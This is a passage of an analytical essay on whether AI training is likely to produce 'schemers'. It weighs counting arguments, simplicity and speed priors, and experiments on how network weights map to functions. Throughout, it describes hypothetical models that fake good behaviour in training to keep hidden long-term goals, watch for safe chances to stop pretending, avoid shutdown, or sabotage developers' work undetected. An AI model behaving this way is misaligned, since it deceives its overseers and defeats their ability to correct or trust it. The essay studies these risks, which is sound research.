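Her other, more serious objection was that training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure rather than searching through programs of different lengths, so a result about random programs may not apply. Hubinger accepted that random programs are a poor model of deep learning in many ways, but used them to show how a valid counting argument works. He said he would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

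People also disagreed about what Hubinger had originally claimed. In an earlier talk, he said that there was essentially only one model of the most trustworthy kind, which doesn't fit well with counting parameter settings, because many settings produce the same behaviour. Asked whether he was counting behaviours or parameters, he said that the two matched fairly closely and that he usually meant one or the other. Readers therefore had some reason to think he was counting behaviours.

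### Carlsmith: expecting overfitting was reasonable

Carlsmith defended the hazy version differently. He agreed that it would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability before they saw the evidence, but he thought this would have been reasonable, because someone who knew nothing about how networks learn shouldn't have been very surprised to find that they overfit.

Carlsmith also doubted that the failure of one prediction based on counting is much evidence against another. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob played golf last week, though we would have predicted the cinema by counting venues. Carlsmith wasn't sure this should make us much less confident that Bob eats at a Chinese restaurant.

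Learning that Bob played golf should probably make us somewhat less confident that he eats Chinese food. Suppose we start out thinking he is equally likely to pick venues at random or to pick types of venue at random. The chance that he eats Chinese food is then about 62%. Golf is much more likely if he picks types at random, so learning that he played it lowers the chance to about 46%. The failed prediction about golf makes us trust the count of venues less, but we still have no particular reason to think he dislikes Chinese food.

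The evidence about overfitting is far stronger than the evidence from one game of golf. Suppose we therefore ignore the number of individual models completely, so that λ is zero. If we gave each kind of model equal probability, schemers would still get 25% if we divided models into four kinds, or 50% if we divided them into schemers and non-schemers. These figures are no more principled than the count they replace, since they depend on how we divide the models. But they illustrate Carlsmith's point that the absence of overfitting isn't in itself evidence that training disfavours schemers.

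To get such evidence, we would need a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. One candidate is behaving consistently in training and on new data. Carlsmith replied that a schemer is, in one sense, perfectly consistent, because it pursues the same long-term goal in both. Another candidate is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Moving from 25% to 0.1% requires evidence that is 333 times as likely if training doesn't produce a schemer as if it does. Refuting the counting argument can't provide evidence that strong, so the 0.1% estimate has to rest mostly on the reasons the AI Optimists essay also briefly lists for thinking that networks are biased against scheming.

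They had a fair reply to the hazy version, though. They said it spreads probability roughly evenly over "ways" of becoming a schemer, but nobody has defined what counts as one way. Carlsmith asked what they would do instead in ordinary cases of ignorance. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it is hard to avoid giving each resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. But everyone agrees on how to count residents, while the dispute about scheming is partly about what to count.

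### Turner: nobody can do the right count yet

Turner had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay and wrote a memo inspired by it. He agreed that counting functions fails, and argued that a repaired argument would have to compare the volumes of parameter space that lead to scheming and to other behaviour. In symbols, if V(S) and V(N) are the volumes of the settings that do well in training and produce schemers and non-schemers, a random setting that does well is a schemer with probability

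V(S) ÷ (V(S) + V(N)).

Estimating these volumes is much harder than listing goals, because it requires knowing how many ways a network could implement each behaviour. A branch of machine learning studies why networks generalise as they do, but Turner thought it was still far from predicting how future designs would generalise on future tasks. He concluded that the existing argument provides almost no evidence. He also considered the counting arguments in his own two papers on power-seeking to be irrelevant.

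Counting parameter settings is difficult partly because many of them produce identical networks. If a layer has ten neurons, we can put them in any of 3,628,800 orders and rearrange their connections to match without changing what the network does. Even a perfectly trustworthy model therefore has many settings. But reordering multiplies the number of settings for schemers in the same way, so this symmetry alone doesn't favour either kind of model. The comparison depends on how tightly each kind of behaviour constrains the parameters.

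Even "volume" needs a definition, because the total volume is infinite if parameters can be any real number. Belrose preferred to use the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters. She didn't consider this a counting argument, since it uses a known distribution instead of assuming an even one. She suggested starting from an existing mathematical description of very wide networks with random parameters. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of argument he liked, but that it is difficult to connect such low-level descriptions to something like deception. Neither produced an estimate for schemers.

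| What we count | Prediction about overfitting | Prediction about scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, all equally likely | None | Schemers are more likely if many more goals lead to scheming |
| Functions from inputs to outputs, all equally likely | Nearly every network overfits, which is false | None that we can trust, because the measure fails for overfitting |
| Programs, with every bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 | Networks generalise if a general rule needs fewer bits than memorising | Schemers are more likely if scheming needs fewer extra bits than a specific goal |
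| Parameter settings, weighted by volume or starting distribution | Networks generalise if general rules occupy more of the space | Unknown, because nobody has estimated the volumes |

Turner was writing about language models trained mostly to predict text and then lightly on human feedback. He explicitly excluded systems trained to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate is for models that pursue goals and have been trained on long, real-world tasks. So even if Turner is right that ordinary chatbots won't become schemers by default, that doesn't settle what to expect from autonomous agents. But even for these agents, we can't infer anything about parameter volume from the number of goals alone.

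### Why schemers seem to outnumber everyone else

In the talk, Hubinger compared three kinds of model to religious figures. A model that shares its developers' values is like Christ, who wants what God wants because he has the same nature. A model that looks up what its developers want is like Martin Luther, who follows the Bible. A schemer is like Blaise Pascal, who behaves well because he fears punishment. Hubinger counted essentially one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

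This count divides the schemers much more finely than the other models. A Pascal with a paperclip goal and one with a staple goal count as two models, even if they behave the same way throughout training, while all the Christs count as one. We can see the effect by supposing that there are 1,000 possible long-term goals and returning to the four ways of collecting gold coins.

| How we tell models apart | Schemers | Non-schemers | Share who are schemers |
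|---|---|---|---|
| Schemers by long-term goal, others by kind | 1,000 | 3 | 99.7% |
| All models by kind | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| All models by kind and long-term preference | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% |

For the last row, we suppose that each non-schemer also has a preference about the distant future that is too weak to affect its behavior in training. A coin-lover that mildly prefers a future full of paperclips then counts separately from one that prefers staples.

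A defender of the argument could object that these mild preferences do nothing, so there is no reason for training to create them, whereas a schemer needs a long-term goal to motivate it. This objection is reasonable, but it is about what training creates, which we can't settle by counting. The first row also still has a problem, because the schemer needs *some* long-term goal but would behave the same way in training whichever one it had.

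The three kinds of non-schemer may also cover more goals than they seem to. Suppose the coins in training have 20 distinctive features, such as being round, yellow and shiny, and that any one of these is enough to tell them apart from everything else. A misgeneralised model could want objects with any combination of one or more of these features. That makes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, goals that all lead to coins, and schemers are now only about 0.1% of the total. We could also divide long-term goals more finely, which would bring the schemers' share back up.

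One commenter on the essay offered a better reason for the imbalance. To do well, a network may need to calculate only one quantity that almost perfectly predicts reward, but it will probably make many predictions about the distant future along the way. If one of these quantities became its goal at random, the goal would more often be about the distant future. With 50 long-range predictions and one prediction of reward, for example, the chance would be 50 in 51, or about 98%.

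This at least counts things inside the network, so researchers could look for them. But it assumes that the network has a slot for its goal and that every quantity is equally likely to fill it. Training adjusts a network according to its reward, so a quantity that tracks reward closely might be much more likely to fill the slot than any single prediction about the far future. The commenter acknowledged that the right measure is hard to know, and that directly pursuing high performance might have as large a share of it as all the long-term outcomes combined.

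### Later restatements

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. The book's website includes a barn-painter example, whose point is that many motives lead to good performance in training. In a later discussion of the AI Optimists essay, a reviewer objected that this point would apply equally to everything else that deep learning does successfully.

The reviewer also questioned whether the number of wrong answers matters at all. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can be about 95% confident that its chance of landing heads is between 57% and 63%. Another participant replied that one should weight each possibility by its probability before counting it, and that good outcomes are still rare under every reasonable weighting he could think of. The reviewer wondered what the counting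 then contributed. This doubt seems justified, because once each possibility has a weight, we can find the probability of a good outcome by adding the weights of the good possibilities, however many there are.

The reviewer cited a video game experiment as evidence that the weights can favour the intended goal. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, and the agent didn't learn any of them.

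Byrnes answered that the game-playing agent was incapable of scheming. If a model understands its situation well enough, *every* long-term goal fits the training data, because the best way to pursue it is to give the right answers until training ends. For such a model, moving the coin wouldn't separate the intended goal from the others. He accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think a model won't scheme, and he wasn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about today's language models.

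The 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares counting goals to using a map. On a Mercator projection, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about 14 times its size. Similarly, if we describe complicated networks only by their goals, two goals that look equally common may correspond to very different numbers of networks. A commenter proposed instead counting all the ways to set the weights of an enormous language model, which the author thought was a more reasonable place to start than random programs.

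## Simplicity priors over goals

Hubinger's way of counting programs makes short ones more likely than long ones, so it is a simplicity prior. Such a prior works even for an infinite list of goals, which can't all have equal probability. It also fits the common intuition that "make paperclips" is a more likely goal than one that takes a thousand pages to write down. Its main weakness is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

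### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print "0" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. We can measure the complexity of a goal in the same way by writing the goal as a program that takes in a description of a world and outputs that world's utility.

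No general method can calculate K. We could run every shorter program to see whether one outputs the string, but we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a prior. Suppose we feed a computer random bits, so that any particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^−k. The probability that the computer outputs x is then

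P(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x, and |p| is the length of p. This is roughly 2^−K(x), because the shortest programs contribute most. The probabilities add up to at most 1 as long as no valid program is the beginning of another. Without that rule, the 2^k programs of each length k would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite.

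Suppose that one goal takes 30 bits to describe, while 2^20 other goals, or about a million, take 60 bits each. If all the goals were equally likely, the group would beat the single goal by about a million to one. With weights of 2^−K, the odds in favour of the single goal are

2^−30 ÷ (2^20 × 2^−60) = 2^10 = 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose we switch to a language in which the single goal takes 45 bits and the others still take 60. The group becomes more likely than the single goal, by 32 to 1. The 15 extra bits that reversed the result are less than two characters of computer text.

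### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The usual response to this problem is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The theorem is true because we can write a translator in one language that runs programs from the other. Putting the translator in front of a program adds the same number of bits whatever the program does.

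However, a constant number of bits can make an enormous difference to probabilities. A translator of c bits can change a goal's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, which is 2^1,000 for even a short translator of 1,000 bits. If the new language makes one goal's description longer and another's shorter, the odds between them can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c).

The theorem is more helpful for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that someone who uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a sequence generated by a program will make a limited number of mistakes, and that changing the language changes this limit only by a constant. With enough data, the choice of language hardly matters, provided the data distinguish between the possibilities. If a schemer and an aligned model behave identically in training, no amount of training data will correct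 for a language that favours one of them.

Leike and Hutter show how bad the choice of prior can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose. The prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives it zero reward forever if it deviates.

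Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and the agent is 99% confident that it is in this environment. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, so the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. It never finds out whether the threat is real, because the environment looks normal to an agent that obeys. Another prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. Both priors come from legitimate general-purpose languages.

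We can use a similar trick on goals. Starting from any language, we can put a 1 in front of every program and let a single 0 stand for any goal we choose, such as shutdown, paperclips or human welfare. Every other goal's description gets only one bit longer, but the chosen goal now has at least half of all the probability. The invariance theorem still holds, because its constant can be as large as the length of the chosen goal's original description.

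We could exclude this contrived language by requiring a natural reference machine, but Leike and Hutter report that attempts to define one have not succeeded. *Simplicity arguments for scheming* describes "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective property that different languages measure imperfectly. Carlsmith says this view may have some merit, since different measures often seem to agree, but he doesn't want to assume it. It seems reasonable to think that a difference of a million bits will probably survive a switch between languages that people actually use, while a difference of 15 bits may not.

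Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is likely. For any computable measure over goals, we can design a code that uses about −log₂ p bits for a goal with probability p. Every such measure is therefore a simplicity prior in some language, and the claim that simple goals are more likely means little unless we choose the language for independent reasons.

### Is shutdown simple?

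The power-seeking theorems give ordinary probabilities only for measures that stay the same when the rewards of different states are swapped. A simplicity prior usually changes under such swaps, because some states are easier to describe than others.

Consider again the agent with ten possible endings, and suppose each possible goal rewards just one of them. If every goal takes equally long to describe, shutdown is best with probability 10%. If the goal that rewards shutdown is s bits shorter than each of the others,

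P(shutdown is best) = 2^s ÷ (2^s + 9).

Shutdown's probability is 47% if it takes 3 bits fewer than the others, 78% if it takes 5 fewer and 99% if it takes 10 fewer. If it takes 3 bits more, its probability falls to 1.4%.

In a realistic environment, a simplicity prior could favor goals that give an agent a reason to stay on, or goals that don't. "Nothing happens" is a short description, but a goal of being switched off has to specify which machine. "As many paperclips as possible" is also short, and an agent with that goal would have a reason to stay on.

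Under a simplicity prior, it matters less how finely the states are divided. A program that gives the same reward to 91 ways of being off is usually shorter than one that gives each its own reward, so listing those 91 ways separately needn't make shutdown much more likely.

Part of the permutation argument also survives. Take the program for any goal that favours shutdown, and add instructions that swap the rewards of shutdown and some other ending. The new program describes a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. If the instructions take b bits, then

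P(avoiding shutdown is favoured) ≥ 2^−b × P(shutdown is favoured).

Turner sketched a proof of this kind. The result is weak, because if b is 20, it guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is at least about a millionth as likely as shutting down. Turner later made a correction that weakened it further. The instructions have to include enough information about the environment to find a suitable swap, so b can be larger in more complex environments.

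Adding more endings doesn't strengthen this bound. If we can swap shutdown with any of n other endings, we get n new goals, but specifying which swap to make takes about log₂ n extra bits. The total weight of the new goals is

n × 2^−(b + log₂ n) = 2^−b,

whatever n is. Under a permutation-symmetric measure, 1,000 alternatives made avoiding shutdown at least 1,000 times as likely as shutdown. That guarantee depended on giving every rearrangement equal weight, which a simplicity prior doesn't do.

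The true probability of avoiding shutdown could still be far higher than the bound. Many goals that favour staying on can be described briefly without starting from a goal that favours shutdown and swapping two rewards.

### Are human values too complex to be likely?

Simplicity priors seem to support the claim that an AI's goals will probably be bad. Arbital's *Complexity of value* adds to the orthogonality thesis the claim that the things we want AIs to want have high Kolmogorov complexity. Without this second claim, a machine could still pursue paperclips, but a good goal might be almost as simple as a bad one, and it might not be especially hard to build a nice AI.

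*Complexity of value* limits this claim to an AI whose makers try to finish it without letting it learn more from humans. A separate LessWrong Wiki article, also titled *Complexity of value*, omits this limit and concludes that because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random AI is very unlikely to maximise them.

The conclusion does follow if we draw goals from a simplicity prior and write each one out in full. If human values took 10,000 bits and a paperclip goal took 1,000, the paperclip goal would be 2^9,000 (about 10^2,709) times as likely.

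But a system can define its goal using what it already knows. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given access to y. If x is a goal based on human values and y is a detailed model of the world that already represents those values, the program only needs to point to the right part of y. A system trained on human writing may well have such a model, because knowing what people value helps it predict what they will write.

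Carlsmith estimates how many bits it might take to point to a concept. If a model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, each can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient system needs no more than 50 bits on average to pick one out. In the previous example, referring to human values might therefore take around 50 bits instead of 10,000.

This is a strong reply to the claim that complexity makes good goals hopelessly unlikely, but it doesn't show that they are likely. If every concept had a 50-bit label and we chose labels at random, the chance of choosing human values would be about one in 10^15. The problem would then be the number of alternatives rather than the complexity of human values. "What people want", "what people say they want" and "what people approve of" could also have labels of similar length, so simplicity might not help to select the right one.

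### Hubinger's comparison of schemers and aligned models

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger also applied a simplicity argument to scheming. In this part of the talk, he assumed that training reliably finds a simple model that does well, regardless of the path training takes, and that doing well requires fully understanding what developers want.

He then divided each model into a model of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. Every successful model needs good versions of the first two, so he compared only the objectives.

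- A model that shares its developers' aims has to include a complete description of those aims.
- A model that looks up what its developers want needs a reference that picks out the right thing in every situation. "Whatever the person in that chair says" would fail if someone else sat down.
- A schemer needs only the simplest goal about the distant future, such as making paperclips.

As the developers' aims become more complicated, the descriptions of the first two objectives get longer, while the description of the schemer's stays the same length. Hubinger concluded that a preference for simplicity would eventually favour schemers.

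He didn't know how large the advantage would be. He described it as the number of bits by which developers are "underwater". If they are ten bits underwater, schemers are favoured by 1,024 to 1, and he thought a fairly modest intervention might correct this. At 10,000 bits, the odds are about 10^3,010 to 1, and developers might have to change training fundamentally.

The argument is weaker when the training objective is simple. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger and his colleagues later suggested that predicting the next piece of text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This gave Hubinger some hope that training on text prediction alone would avoid producing schemers. Carlsmith didn't understand why predicting text would be much simpler than getting reward during an episode, another goal that could make a model do well without scheming.

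A commenter on the talk objected that a schemer must also represent its developers' aims, because otherwise it couldn't imitate a model that shared them. The schemer's world model must therefore contain a description of those aims and some way to refer to it. An aligned model could use the same reference as its objective, so it needn't be more complex than the schemer.

The commenter later accepted Hubinger's view for when only simplicity matters. When an audience member raised a similar objection, Hubinger had answered that a schemer's understanding of what developers want doesn't have to be in its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, because the model can work this out each time it runs. An extremely compact schemer might store little more than a simple goal and a general ability to reason. An aligned model this compact couldn't point to a stored description of what developers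 want, so it would need extra bits to specify what it should care about.

This answers the objection for a very compact model. But large language models store a lot of knowledge about people in their weights, so the commenter's original point seems right for those models.

### How many bits would a schemer save?

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much capacity a large network would save by leaving honesty out of its objective. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. The saving would then be no more than a millionth of the network's capacity.

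Even this figure is too high if the model already needs the concept of honesty to understand its training, because a schemer then saves parameters only in the pointer to its goal. With 2^50 concepts and one parameter for each bit, it would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

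Whether the saving is small depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. Fifty parameters are a negligible share of a trillion, but if probability is proportional to 2^−K, where K is the model's complexity in bits, saving 50 bits makes a model about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't assume that training follows such a rule. If each bit counted for only a fiftieth as much, the same saving would make the model only twice as likely. So to get from bits to a probability, we need to know how much each bit counts, and neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith estimates this.

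Carlsmith also asks why pointing to a complex concept should take more bits than pointing to a simple one. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once a model has both concepts, "go for that" might be equally short for each. One possible answer is that the model keeps its concepts in something like a numbered list. If pleasure is number 15 and *wabi-sabi* is number 125,355, writing those numbers in binary takes 4 and 17 bits.

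On this picture, a schemer's advantage comes from having more goals to choose from. Suppose a million concepts are listed in random order, and 1,000 of them could motivate scheming while only one could motivate good behaviour without scheming. The first of the 1,000 will be at about position 1,000, which takes 10 bits to specify. The other goal will be at position 500,000 on average, which takes 19 bits. The schemer's goal takes nine fewer bits, so it is 512 times as likely under a 2^−K prior. Counting the goals would give odds of 1,000 to 1, so the simplicity argument largely reproduces the counting argument.

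The order of the list probably isn't random, though. Concepts that matter a lot in training, such as the developers' objective and reward itself, might be especially easy to use as goals. Carlsmith points out that this would help non-schemers as well as schemers.

Unless we assume training has this kind of influence, the simplicity argument has an odd implication. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough preference for simplicity would produce a model with that goal, even if developers had trained it to collect gold coins and hydrogen had never come up. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most stories about schemers involve a goal with some connection to training, such as collecting gold things forever.

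A strong preference for simplicity could also remove a model's reason to scheme. If training keeps replacing the model's goal with a simpler one, the model can't protect its original goal by behaving well.

### Speed priors

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior, which also favours programs that finish quickly. In a simple version of the idea, a program of length l that takes t steps has a weight of

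2^−l ÷ t,

so doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit.

Hubinger agreed that schemers do worse on speed. A model that wants gold coins can start looking for them at once, while a schemer that wants paperclips first has to work out that collecting coins will help it later. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to keep checking whether it could safely stop pretending, possibly while developers try to trick it with fake opportunities. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught.

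Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation a schemer needs to decide to behave well. Suppose a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in a row for each input, and the decision takes ten of them. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards getting reward. A simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, a thousand times less, so he thinks the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. He admits that both effects could be too small to matter, and that a model with a memory might not have to make the decision every time.

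The simple speed prior leads to a different conclusion, because running for 0.1% longer adds only about 0.0014 bits to a program's penalty. The schemer would have to run 512 times as long to cancel the nine bits it saved in the list of concepts. Carlsmith's comparison therefore relies on a different idea, that training will penalise a model for wasting its limited steps. This is plausible, since the model could have used those steps to improve its answer. But we can compare a percentage of computation with a percentage of parameters only if we know how much each contributes to performance.

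Developers could try to strengthen the penalty by giving models less time to compute an answer. Hubinger doubted that this would work without making the models much less capable. He cited an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the models that did worst on new data were the smallest ones that could fit the training data perfectly. He took this as evidence that selecting for the least computation produces models that generalise badly.

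However, simplicity can also mean having fewer parameters, and in that sense the same experiment counts against choosing the simplest model that fits the data. Hubinger avoids this problem by defining simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, which can be short even if the network is large.

### What should be simple?

Arbital's random utility function applies the simplicity prior to goals alone. The usual reason for preferring simple hypotheses is that the world seems to follow fairly simple patterns, so simple guesses about it are more often right. Carlsmith notes that this reason doesn't apply to goals. Unless some goals are objectively correct, there is no true goal for a simple guess to match. A prior over goals alone can express someone's expectations, but to predict a system's goals, we would need evidence that training tends to produce simple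 ones.

Another option is to apply the prior to the whole program. This is more realistic because training rewards what the whole system does. A prior over whole programs also counts any extra machinery that scheming requires. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger's division into three parts may leave out some of this machinery, especially if a model's goals are mixed up with its habits and ways of reasoning.

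Even a simple program can be interpreted as having different goals. A program that chooses the action with the highest score under a reward function R behaves exactly like one that chooses the action with the lowest score under −R. The second takes only a few more bits to specify, yet it seems to have the opposite goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) raises this kind of problem for attempts to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. If we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't rely on simplicity to separate its preferences from its mistakes. A prior over programs therefore gives us a measure over behaviour, and we need further assumptions to turn it into a measure over goals.

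A simplicity prior is easiest to defend when applied to the network's weights, if we want to predict the results of training. The language is then no longer arbitrary, because the network's design determines which algorithms take few parameters. Carlsmith prefers this version for a similar reason, and adds that training favours using fewer parameters for one purpose because the model can use the rest to improve its performance elsewhere.

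This version is also the hardest to apply. Nobody knows how many parameters it takes to turn a concept a network already has into a goal it pursues. Training may also be too imprecise for a saving of 50 parameters in a trillion to affect the result, particularly if developers stop it early. Experiments on real networks could help to answer these questions, but no experiment could determine which programming language to use for a prior over all possible goals.

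## The distribution of goals that training produces

Some of these experiments train a network many times, with different random initial weights and a different data order each time, and count how often each result occurs. The frequencies form a measure that comes from the training process, so nobody has to choose one by appealing to symmetry or simplicity. Goals are hard to count because no one knows how to identify a trained network's goal. Researchers have therefore mostly counted functions, where a function is the list of outputs a network gives, one for each input.

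### From weights to functions

Before training, developers set a network's weights at random, usually by drawing them from a bell curve. Every setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, so a distribution over weights gives a distribution over functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the rule that takes weights to functions the "parameter-function map" in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

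A tiny network shows why some functions come up more often than others. Suppose its input x is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, or reverse it. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the two constant functions have probability 37.5% each, and copying and reversing have 12.5% each. The output depends on the sign of b when the input is 0, and on the sign of w + b when the input is 1. Both values include b, so they usually have the same sign, which makes the function constant.

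Now suppose the only training example maps input 0 to output 0. This rules out "always 1" and "reverse". If we keep drawing random weights until they fit the example, we get "always 0" 75% of the time and "copy" 25% of the time. Someone who treated all functions as equally likely would have predicted 50% for each.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. They fitted a curve that matched the counts well, and on that curve the probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude, though the samples covered only part of this range and the rest is extrapolated. The most common function has a probability of about 1.1%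 on the curve, compared with 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. All of the most common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression method could greatly shorten their lists of outputs.

### Does training follow the volumes?

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that this process picks almost evenly among the weight settings that fit the data. If so, training should more often produce functions that occupy more of the weight space.

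Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They did this a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from new random weights each time and stopping when the network made no mistakes on them. They then recorded each trained network's answers on 100 new images and counted each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers as a separate function.

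For comparison, they estimated how often random weights that fit the training images would give each set of answers. Finding such weights by guessing would take far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two distributions were close. Both put 90% of their probability on the same few tens of sets of answers, out of 10^30. The sets of answers that turned up in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. On average, the trained networks got 1.9% of the new images wrong, and the random ones 1.6%.

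Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement with other optimisers, network types and data, including clothing images and film reviews, although changing the optimiser shifted the probabilities slightly. The result is impressive, but the new images were of the same kind as the training images, and the common functions differed in only a few answers. People worry about goals on inputs unlike any in training, and the experiment provides little evidence about those.

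It also left open whether the bias towards simple functions was responsible for the good results, because the researchers couldn't vary that bias much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, could vary it by using a type of network whose bias weakens when the starting weights are more spread out. They returned to the seven-input problem, trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the network usually found a function simpler than the target. When the standard deviation was 8, it tended to find a more complex one, and its predictions for simple targets were much worse.

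The weaker bias was still strong in absolute terms. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It wasn't enough because there are so many complex functions. The number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then together they have a weight of

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

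When α is 1, every level of complexity gets the same total weight. When α is 0.9, functions of complexity 100 together outweigh those of complexity 20 by 2^8, or 256 to 1, even though each simple function is far likelier than each complex one. The same arithmetic would apply to goals. Even if training favours simple goals, we can't tell whether to expect one unless we know how strongly it favours them compared with how fast the number of goals grows with complexity.

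Mingard and colleagues then predicted the results of training without using any trained networks. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, it fits m randomly chosen examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a one in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied these probabilities by the prior from random weights, grouped the functions by complexity, and compared the result with networks trained from 1,000 different starting points. The prediction matched the main trends for both networks and for several sizes of training set.

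*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two other tests, which gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein guessed weights at random until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that, in many cases, typical networks that fitted the data did as well as trained ones or better.

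Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights and restricted each weight to +1 or −1 to make the number of settings finite. Their method takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. They can then calculate how many settings have each level of accuracy from the amount of steering needed to visit every level equally often. The table gives their basic network's accuracy on new images of handwritten digits, where guessing would get 10% right.

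| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Network trained by gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank with more data in most comparisons, though a few gaps widened slightly between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, the gaps were still between 5 and 14 points. So volume is a reasonable first guess when the data constrain the answer fairly tightly, and the optimiser matters more when they don't.

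This is a problem for using volume to predict goals. A language model learns from trillions of words, but very few of them may involve situations in which a trustworthy model and a schemer would act differently. The training data relevant to choosing between those two could be closer to 30 images than to 600. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the agreement in the 2020 experiments may not extend to the cases that matter most.

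### Volume depends on how we measure the weights

Changing the scale of the weights can change the volume that belongs to a function. Many networks use neurons that pass on their total input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function. Suppose the neuron has three incoming weights and one outgoing weight. The change stretches any region of weight settings tenfold in three directions and shrinks it tenfold in one, so the volume grows by a factor of

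10³ ÷ 10 = 100.

The old and new regions contain networks that behave identically, but one region is 100 times as large as the other. The factor of 100 is the Jacobian of the transformation of the weights, as in the earlier examples with lengths and angles.

Rescaling also affects flatness, which researchers often use as a stand-in for volume. A trained network sits at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely increase its error. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights takes up 2^N times the volume. For 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10^301. But Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rescaling can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one, so flatness can only be compared at a fixed scale.

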